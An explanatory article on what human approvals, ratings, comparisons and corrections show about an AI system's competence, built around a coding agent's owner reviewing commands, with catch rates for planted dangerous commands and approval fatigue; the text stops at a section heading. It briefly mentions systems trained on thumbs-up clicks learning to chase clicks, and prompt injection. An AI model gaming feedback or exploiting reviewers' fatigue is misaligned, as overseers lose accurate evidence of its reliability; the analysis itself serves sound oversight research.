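# Human feedback as evidence of a learning system's competence

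## What human feedback is asked to show

In machine learning, human feedback consists of people's judgements of what a system produces or does. For example, a paid annotator picks the better of two answers, a doctor marks a model's advice as unsafe, a user presses a thumbs-up button, or a programmer lets a coding agent run a command. Developers use these judgements to train and evaluate systems, and people who supervise a system use them to help decide how far to trust it. Below, a *rater* is anyone who gives such a judgement, and a *verdict* is a single approval, rejection, rating or comparison.

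Suppose that a software company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a task by running commands and editing files. The agent's owner sees each action before it happens and allows or refuses it. The owner has now allowed a thousand proposals in a row, reading them takes up a good part of every day, and the owner must decide whether to stop. (The count has to be of proposals. A refused command never runs, so a log of the commands that ran would show perfect approval however bad the proposals had been.)

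Many people now have to decide how much a system may do without their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In August 2026 the company replaced approval of each action with an automated check as the default on several of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives part of the reason: users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic granted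 that most of the commands were probably safe, but inferred that many users were clicking by reflex, so the 97% alone doesn't show that the agent almost never proposes anything objectionable. In the company's own experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

### Four claims and their premises

The thousand approvals might support any of four claims. The weakest is *approval*, which means that the owner found these actions acceptable. *Correctness* means that the actions were in fact right. *Competence* means that the agent acts correctly across the range of work from which the thousand actions came. *Transfer* extends this to other kinds of work, or to the same work under other conditions, such as with nobody reviewing. The owner needs evidence of transfer to justify ending review, but the log holds evidence of approval.

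Even reading feedback as approval assumes that the owner was judging and not just clicking. Comparisons need more careful interpretation. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct. It is better than the alternative shown, but both may be wrong.

To infer correctness from approval, the owner has to assume that raters' verdicts follow the *ground truth*, which is whether an output was in fact correct or acceptable, as determined by a better check than the rater's verdict. For a command, that check might be a test suite or an inspection of the database a week later. For a mathematics problem, an answer key is enough. Developers often turn to raters because they have no easy check of this kind, and in those cases the assumption is hardest to test.

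*Competence* means a system's tendency to act correctly over a stated range of situations, as distinct from its record on the cases that somebody reviewed. The word comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion (performance). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. A child, for example, may fail a psychologist's test because she misunderstood the wording. Harding and Sharadin's definition, reported in *Just aware enough* (2026), requires success that is reliable under suitable conditions and not a coincidence, which rules out memorised answers.

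How many successes would be enough, and of what sort? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the same problem for benchmarks, the standard test sets of machine learning. A system $f$ that faces $n$ test cases has the average error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a case, $y_i$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch (0 or 1 if an action is simply right or wrong). This average estimates the error to expect on further cases if three conditions hold. The test cases must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of the conditions sometimes suffice, though the margin of error may then grow and the sample with it.

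The owner's log meets these conditions poorly. Forty consecutive commands from one afternoon's debugging are closer to one independent case than to forty. The log also records the owner's verdicts, whereas the formula uses correct answers, so the log's average estimates how likely the owner is to object to the next action. This estimate matches the agent's error rate only to the extent that the verdicts match the ground truth.

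Some philosophers define competence more strictly. Haas and colleagues reserve *moral competence* for a system that produces acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises as a facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. On the definition used here, a system that acts correctly for odd reasons is still competent over the range where it does so, but its reasons matter as evidence of how it will act outside that range. Haas and colleagues make a similar point in their *Nature* paper, quoted by the university news site UAB Reporter (2026), when they call moral competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

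Transfer requires the new situations to resemble the reviewed ones in every respect that affects how the agent behaves. This can fail even when researchers try to ensure it. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures. But the models kept their ranking, so Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as a guide to which model is better but doubt it as a guide to how often a model will err elsewhere, which is what the agent's owner needs to know.

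Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, also raises a logical difficulty taken from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before a certain date is green. Those emeralds fit the rule "all emeralds are green", but they fit the rule "green if first examined before that date, and otherwise blue" equally well. The thousand approvals likewise fit "this agent runs commands safely", "this agent runs commands safely on small projects" and "this agent runs commands safely while somebody checks them", and so would another thousand of the same sort. The owner can distinguish between these claims by deliberately varying the tasks, for example by including a batch of large projects, or by observing the agent directly under the conditions they have in mind.

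Reynolds's main point is that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. For example, one study might find that programmers reliably spot errors in short scripts, and another that programmers approve nearly everything an agent does on month-long projects. Both studies may be sound, but together they don't show that the long projects are correct, because nobody tested whether programmers can reliably spot errors in projects like these. Reynolds cites a real gap of this kind in legal research software. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

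### Training on verdicts and testing with them

Developers use many human verdicts directly in training. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system towards outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between alternative outputs and fit the predicting model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the predicting model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022 and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks the answers to mathematical or coding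 problems.

In RLHF, the model that predicts raters' judgments is called the *reward model*. It usually starts as a copy of the instruction-following language model, which developers retrain to give any answer a single number, higher for the sort of answer that raters chose. People can judge only a sample of what a system produces, so the reward model scores the rest. As a proxy for the raters, it inherits whatever they rewarded. An accurate answer and a merely charming one can also get the same score, and the single number hides the reasons for it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) puts this weakness at the centre of its case for rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an evaluator scores one by one.

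When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, Lambert notes, the company may use the choice to train its next model or only to compare the models it has. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studies only comparison and finds that most pairs of models in large preference datasets differ by such small margins that, to tell them apart, evaluators would need far more judgements than they usually collect. A tie in such a test often results from too few judgements, so it is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

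Whether a verdict was used in training matters a great deal for a claim of competence. A verdict kept out of training is an observation of the system, while one used in training helps cause the system's later behavior. Later approval then shows, in part, that training led the system to produce what raters approve. Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition excludes this dependence, which can also arise without retraining. If the owner of the coding agent kept rewriting its instructions until the refusals stopped, the unbroken run of approvals is partly a result of those rewrites, and fresh tasks would be a better test.

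### What a rater is there to do

So far, a verdict has meant a rater's report, which may be true or false, but developers do not always use verdicts that way. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters (Coyne calls them annotators) can play. Coyne finds all three in the research literature, where researchers seldom say which they intend.

Raters in the role of *extension* stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves. The InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Designers can overrule a rater they think got a case wrong.

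When raters serve as *evidence*, they may know or notice something that the designers do not, so it is irrational for the designers to ignore them. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category. Its developers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, did not filter the workers for agreement, and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. Raters' verdicts may be evidence of a plain fact or of what a community believes, and Coyne treats the two separately.

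Raters have *authority* because of who they are. A random, representative group of citizens might act as a miniature legislature, whose decision would give the designers a reason to act even if it didn't persuade them. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues in which a developer chooses which groups should decide how a system classifies a comment and what share of the jury each group gets.

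Each role calls for a different way of running the process:

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, and against one another | A single yes or no, usually by majority |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Against one another | A single yes or no is defensible |
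| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Neither agreement with designers nor agreement among raters is a fair test | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither agreement with designers nor agreement among raters is a fair test | Whatever procedure is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

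Only the evidence role supports a claim of competence on factual matters. Coyne gives the example of judging whether a model has recommended the right dose of a medicine. Raters who extend the designers' judgement can show that the model recommends what the designers would have recommended, but the designers may know nothing about medicine. Raters with authority can settle whether the model should answer such questions at all, but they can't change which dose is dangerous. A rater's verdict is evidence about a fact only if the rater was trying to get the fact right and had some means of doing so. Coyne allows one exception, when the designers want the system to follow the facts. Extension is then much the same as evidence, and the designers should choose raters who know the subject over raters who resemble them.

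Asking raters to report facts does not make their reports reliable. The argument for deciding facts by majority vote goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that raters err independently and are right more often than not. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

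Outside factual matters, the better check may be the designers' considered view. A company can largely decide for itself whether its assistant should sound excited or neutral, and raters who apply its judgement to new cases can show that the system is competent at following the house style.

The meaning of disagreement between raters depends on their role. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 10% of cases. (Agreement doesn't set a similar limit on their errors, since they may share a mistake.) Under extension, disagreement is noise around a view that the designers could state if asked. Where raters are evidence of a community's views, a split of 60 to 40 over whether a song lyric is offensive may be what the developers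 set out to measure, and a quality filter that removed the 40 would distort the result. Under authority, the same split is a dispute, and the developers owe both sides a fair way of settling it. Some disagreement also comes from the instructions. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This wording leaves open whose standard applies, so some raters were probably answering different questions, and Coyne suspects that wording of this sort partly explains why raters so often disagree.

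The owner of the coding agent also plays more than one role, often within the same minute. The owner decides whether to pay for a new hosting service, so an approval settles that question, but the owner can be wrong about whether a command will delete only temporary files. The log records both kinds of approval as "allowed". Coyne advises developers to split the rater's task into separate dimensions and treat each according to its role. The owner could do the same afterward by going through the thousand approvals and setting aside those that only expressed a wish. The rest, probably a good deal fewer than a thousand, would bear on whether the agent gets its facts right.

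## How approval and rejection are collected

The coding agent's owner gives one kind of verdict, a yes or no before each command runs. Developers also collect several other kinds, and each leaves a different record:

| Format | What the rater sees | What the log keeps | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | One proposed or finished action | Yes or no | Whether the action met the rater's standard at the time |
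| Numerical rating | One output, often beside others | A number | How much the rater liked it, on a scale each rater uses differently |
| Pairwise comparison | Two outputs for the same request | The winner | Which output the rater thought better, but not whether either was good |
| Correction | An output the rater wants changed | An edit or a complaint | What the rater thought was wrong, and perhaps what would be right |
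| Interruption | Work in progress | When the rater stopped it | That the rater wanted to step in, but not why |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | An answer to the user's own request | A click, if the user bothers | That this user was pleased or annoyed |
| Silence | Anything or nothing | No entry | Very little, unless somebody knows that the rater was looking |

### Approvals and changing standards

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict these responses and takes the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb a hill.

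A keypress does not show which action the trainer had in mind. Tetris moves came less than once a second, so trainers could respond to each one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can react, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each keypress over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A similar problem arises when the owner of a coding agent rejects a twenty-step plan, since the log does not show which step was bad.

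The Tetris programs were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game, and Knox and Stone knew of no method that learned faster. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program play any better. Yet other methods had reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The trainers may have been right about this program's limits, but their decision to stop didn't show that it played well.

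Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, but did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones, and told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. On its first two walks, a bad dog went straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

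The first step of the third walk was the same for everyone, but it got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action relative to what the learner currently does. They modelled this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the *advantage*:

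$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of the learner's usual behavior from that situation. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle route has an advantage of about +5 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst route, about −5 for one that nearly always takes the best, and about zero for one that nearly always takes the middle route. The formula fits the experiment only loosely, because it predicts that participants would be indifferent when the alright dog repeated its usual detour, but they punished it.

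A steady approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady competence. If the coding agent's owner becomes stricter as the agent improves, approvals may stay at 95% while the agent makes half as many mistakes. Approvals may also stay at 95% while the agent gets worse, if the owner gets used to worse work. The dog trainers knew they were teaching, and teachers tend to praise progress, but an owner who only wants to know whether a command is safe may keep a steadier standard.

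A system can also misinterpret feedback by treating it as a fixed score. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, rewarding it many times in quick succession. When they later gave it a single, smaller reward for staying still, it moved away, because TAMER had treated the reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats any positive feedback as a reason to repeat the behavior more often. One of the researchers used it to teach a robot five behaviors, each in under two minutes. But COACH's success depends on what trainers mean by their feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can learn sub-optimal behavior under three plausible feedback schemes, including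 one in which feedback equals the action's advantage, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

### What people say they want and what they reward

It is hard to tell what a numerical rating measures, even though it seems to hold more information than a yes or no. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, then talked to several models at once and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Their highest stated priorities were helpfulness and factual content, at nearly 90 out of 100. The survey did not ask about length.

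Length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same message, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Warnings and caveats made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether people who cared more about a quality rewarded it more, and the answer depended on how they measured the quality. With simple text measures, such as counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, they found no link on average. But people who cared especially about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight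 in their ratings.

People's ratings partly reflect their perception of the qualities they say they value. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. Longer answers may have earned some of their extra points by containing more information, but a high average rating is not a measure of accuracy, even when it comes from people who rank factual content among their top priorities.

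### Comparisons

A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may still be confident that it is better than another answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a reason to collect comparisons. Developers usually convert them into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that

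$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a rater will choose A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 3 points higher than B, it is about 95%.

To train a reward model, developers reverse this calculation, adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so the less probable choice changes the scores more.

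Now add any constant $c$ to both scores:

$$(s_A + c) - (s_B + c) = s_A - s_B$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the comparisons as well as 2 and 1, or −8 and −9. Comparisons can therefore rank answers or systems without showing that any of them is good enough. Suppose one medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 20% of cases and another does so in 40%. Doctors who compare them may well choose the first most of the time, and a leaderboard would rank it first, even though neither is fit to use.

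The constant can also differ between requests, because raters only compare answers to the same request. If a reward model gives a tax answer 4 and a medical answer 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the tax answer is better. A score is also not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step wherever a developer needs such a probability, for example to decide which outputs to block. This calibration requires some outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Developers could also include a barely acceptable answer in each comparison, so that raters show which of the other answers are better than it.

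In the model, each answer also has one stable score, but raters sometimes reverse their own choices. Even consistent choices may depend little on correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that raters may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong.

### Corrections

A correction can show both that somebody disliked an answer and what was wrong with it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this detail helps. They had an AI model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the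 answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

Without feedback, the smaller model repaired about 49% of the answers. A bare statement that something was wrong raised the rate to about 60%, a description of the problem to 66%, and instructions for fixing it to 81%. A rejection is most like the bare statement, so it helps but leaves out most of what a user could contribute. Feedback from real conversations also raised the smaller model's success from 26% to 53% and the larger model's from 70% to 89%.

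An AI judge often missed these improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. In the real conversations, the judge chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it preferred the other revision or called a tie. Revisions made without feedback tended to change the style more and the content less, and the judge was biased towards style changes.

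The researchers suggest that users were supplying information the models did not have. In a further test on the planted errors, the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions. It was right 88% of the time about errors it could repair unaided, but 72% of the time about errors it could repair only with feedback. Developers who use AI judges to decide whether user feedback is worth collecting may therefore undervalue it most for errors that models cannot repair without it.

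The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Another AI model judged whether each revision had solved the user's problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For planted errors the kappa was 0.81, but the judge still missed many repairs, choosing the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

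Corrections can also reflect a user's preferences rather than errors in the response. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake in the recipe. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the real feedback, it classed only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

Interruptions are harder to interpret. Claude Code users who stop the agent may have seen an error, remembered a requirement or lost patience. Unless they explain why, the log shows only when they stopped it.

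### Users who choose when to respond

Most users never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample had about 36,000 turns of conversation with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%.

Nam and colleagues looked for feedback in what the developers typed next. A language model detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, and negative feeling was roughly seven times as common as positive. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. This method gives a company far more feedback than the buttons do, but it still measures satisfaction. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

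The users who do click are also a biased sample, because people respond mainly when something has delighted or, more often, annoyed them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system that appeared to satisfy users 34% of the time, when the corrected estimate was 83%. Let $q$ be the share of answers that satisfy users, $r_+$ the share of satisfied users who click and $r_-$ the share of dissatisfied users who click. If everyone who clicks reports honestly, then

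$$\text{share of clicks that are thumbs-up} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 8,300 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 9.5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 83 positive clicks and about 161 negative ones, so 34% are positive. A system that satisfied only 34% of users would produce the same counts if 2.44% of satisfied and dissatisfied users alike clicked, so the company can't tell from the clicks alone which system it has.

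Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on simulated feedback, treating GPT-4's ratings as correct. The simple average of the clicks was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without outside knowledge of response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. With rough assumptions about those rates, the error fell to 4 to 13 points. They say operators can get the necessary figures from the feedback channel itself, but the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on how many answers were bad as well as on how readily people complain. A company would have firmer evidence if it asked a random sample of users to rate answers and most of them replied.

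Even a perfect correction of this sort would recover only how satisfied users were, and users have no reason to complain about mistakes they haven't noticed. Companies that train a system on thumbs-up clicks face further problems, because the system then learns to get those clicks.

A trainer who gives no feedback might have stopped paying attention or might have left, satisfied with the result, so Knox and Stone designed TAMER to learn nothing from silence. The effect of silence also depends on the software. If the owner of a coding agent does nothing, the agent stops if it has to wait for approval, but continues if it may proceed unless somebody objects. A company that switches from the first default to the second can make thousands of unanswered prompts look like consent, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

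### Actions that never run

The owner's verdicts also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If the owner refuses a command to clear some temporary files, they don't find out whether it would have been harmless. If they allow it and it deletes something important, the mistake may come to light within a day. Banks similarly never learn which of the loan applicants they turned down would have repaid. An overcautious owner could refuse good commands for months without seeing any evidence that they were harmless.

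This selection also distorts the agent's record. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 commands, 50 of them harmful, and the owner refuses 40 of the harmful ones and none of the others. Of the 960 commands that run, 10 do harm, or about 1%. If the owner stopped reviewing and the agent kept proposing the same mixture, the rate would be 5%. The owner could learn more by running refused commands on a disposable copy of the system, at least when their effects would stay inside the copy.

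### Who the raters are

Users know what they were trying to do, but many judgments come from paid raters who review answers to other people's requests. In 2025, Nieman Lab described one rater who reviewed anonymised chat histories from products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, mostly in half-hour blocks. Most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. For a cover letter, she would check that it included the experience the job description asked for, made grammatical sense and had the right tone, but the chat might not show whether the applicant had that experience.

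OpenAI also uses contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. They rate and criticise the answers, checking for flattery among other things. Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this sort of work. One admitted it and shared what they said was a termination letter. Another described people using AI "all the time". Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies raters. Mercor said it prohibits the use of language models and removes anyone it catches using them.

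Cox gives no figure for how many ratings came from AI, and supervisors would find it hard to produce one. An internal document forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work that arrives too quickly. The first two signs can appear in written criticism but not in a bare choice between two answers, which supervisors would have to judge by its timing or by a pattern across many choices.

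A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The damage is limited if few raters do this. Suppose that conscientious raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the share of verdicts favoring the better answer falls to 77%. If one in ten instead tries to pick the worse answer and succeeds 80% of the time, the share falls to 74%. Developers can still find the better answer by collecting more verdicts.

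Collecting more verdicts helps much less if the raters consult AI. Raters who ask the same or similar models will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement may look like the result of careful work. They may also miss the kind of improvement that Don-Yehiya and colleagues' AI judge missed, even though the developer has paid for human judgement.

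## Calculating what approvals imply about errors

An approval is evidence that an output is good only if raters approve good outputs at a higher rate than bad ones. The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that raters reject. The *false-approval rate* is the share of bad outputs that they approve, or one minus the catch rate. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of good outputs that they reject. To measure these rates, researchers need outputs they already know to be good or bad, and they usually plant the bad ones.

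The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is how much more probable that verdict is if the output is good than if it is bad. With a catch rate of $c$ and a false-rejection rate of $f$,

$$LR_{\text{approval}} = \frac{1-f}{1-c} \qquad\qquad LR_{\text{rejection}} = \frac{f}{c}$$

The ratio tells an observer how far to move the odds that the output is good:

$$\text{odds after the verdict} = \text{odds before the verdict} \times LR$$

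Suppose that 90% of outputs are good, so the odds that an output is good are 9 to 1, and that a rater rejects 80% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. A good output is then 4.75 times as likely to be approved as a bad one (0.95/0.20), so an approval raises the odds to about 43 to 1, or a probability of 98%. A good output is one sixteenth as likely to be rejected as a bad one (0.05/0.80), so a rejection lowers the probability to 36%. If a rater approves everything, good and bad outputs are equally likely to be approved, so an approval doesn't change the odds.

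### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts gives a catch rate for the kind of decision that the coding agent's owner makes. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. With so many testers, chance could move this figure by only about two percentage points either way.

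Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

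The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated may also have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check should replace manual approval in a product it sells. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

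Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to dislike, and the rejection rates are consistent with both explanations. The approval rate for prompts rose from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026 to 97% in August. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less attentive. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule telling the software to stop asking about certain shell commands.

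### What one approval is worth

Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused safe commands, so calculating a likelihood ratio requires an estimate from another source. If nearly all prompts in ordinary use are for safe commands, users approve about 97% of safe commands. An approval is then 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12, times as probable for a safe command as for a dangerous one. A rejection is 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5, times as probable for a dangerous command as for a safe one.

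Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, to an owner with these error rates. The owner approves roughly 9,600 safe commands (9,900 × 0.97) and about 86 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share falls only from 1% of proposed commands to 0.89% of approved ones. Of the roughly 310 rejected commands, about 4.4% are dangerous. A rejection is much stronger evidence than an approval, but most rejected commands are still safe.

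This calculation combines figures from two groups, testers in an artificial environment and customers at work. If the testers would have refused 10% of safe commands, the ratio by which an approval favours safety falls to 1.04, and a rejection favours danger by only 1.4. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring both error rates in the same people. In one part of the study, 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases, and allowed or denied each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the others.

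In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of 80 correct scores.

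| Raters | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | How far an approval favours a good output | How far a rejection favours a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 3% (from ordinary users) | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 3% (from ordinary users) | 1.02 | 1.7 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 2.3 | 10 |
| Dong and colleagues' experts | 44% | 10% | 1.6 | 4.4 |

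A rejection by one of the teaching experts is about as strong evidence as a rejection by one of Anthropic's testers, but the expert's approval is stronger evidence than the tester's. An approval's likelihood ratio cannot exceed $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the share of bad outputs the rater catches, even if the rater never rejects a good output. For one approval to multiply the odds that an output is good by ten, the rater must catch at least 90% of bad outputs, and none of these groups came close to that rate.

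The experts' figures have their own weaknesses. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that someone could verify from the video itself, which probably made them easier to catch. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake nobody had planted, and all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their unaided reviews. The false alarms may not all be false either, because a single researcher set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. In an experiment with AI judges, reported in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had people review 25 apparent false alarms, and none was a genuine false alarm. The judges had found other real errors, the labels were mistaken, or the cases were unclear. A study that plants errors and treats everything else as correct can therefore overstate false rejections.

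### Catch rates change with the work

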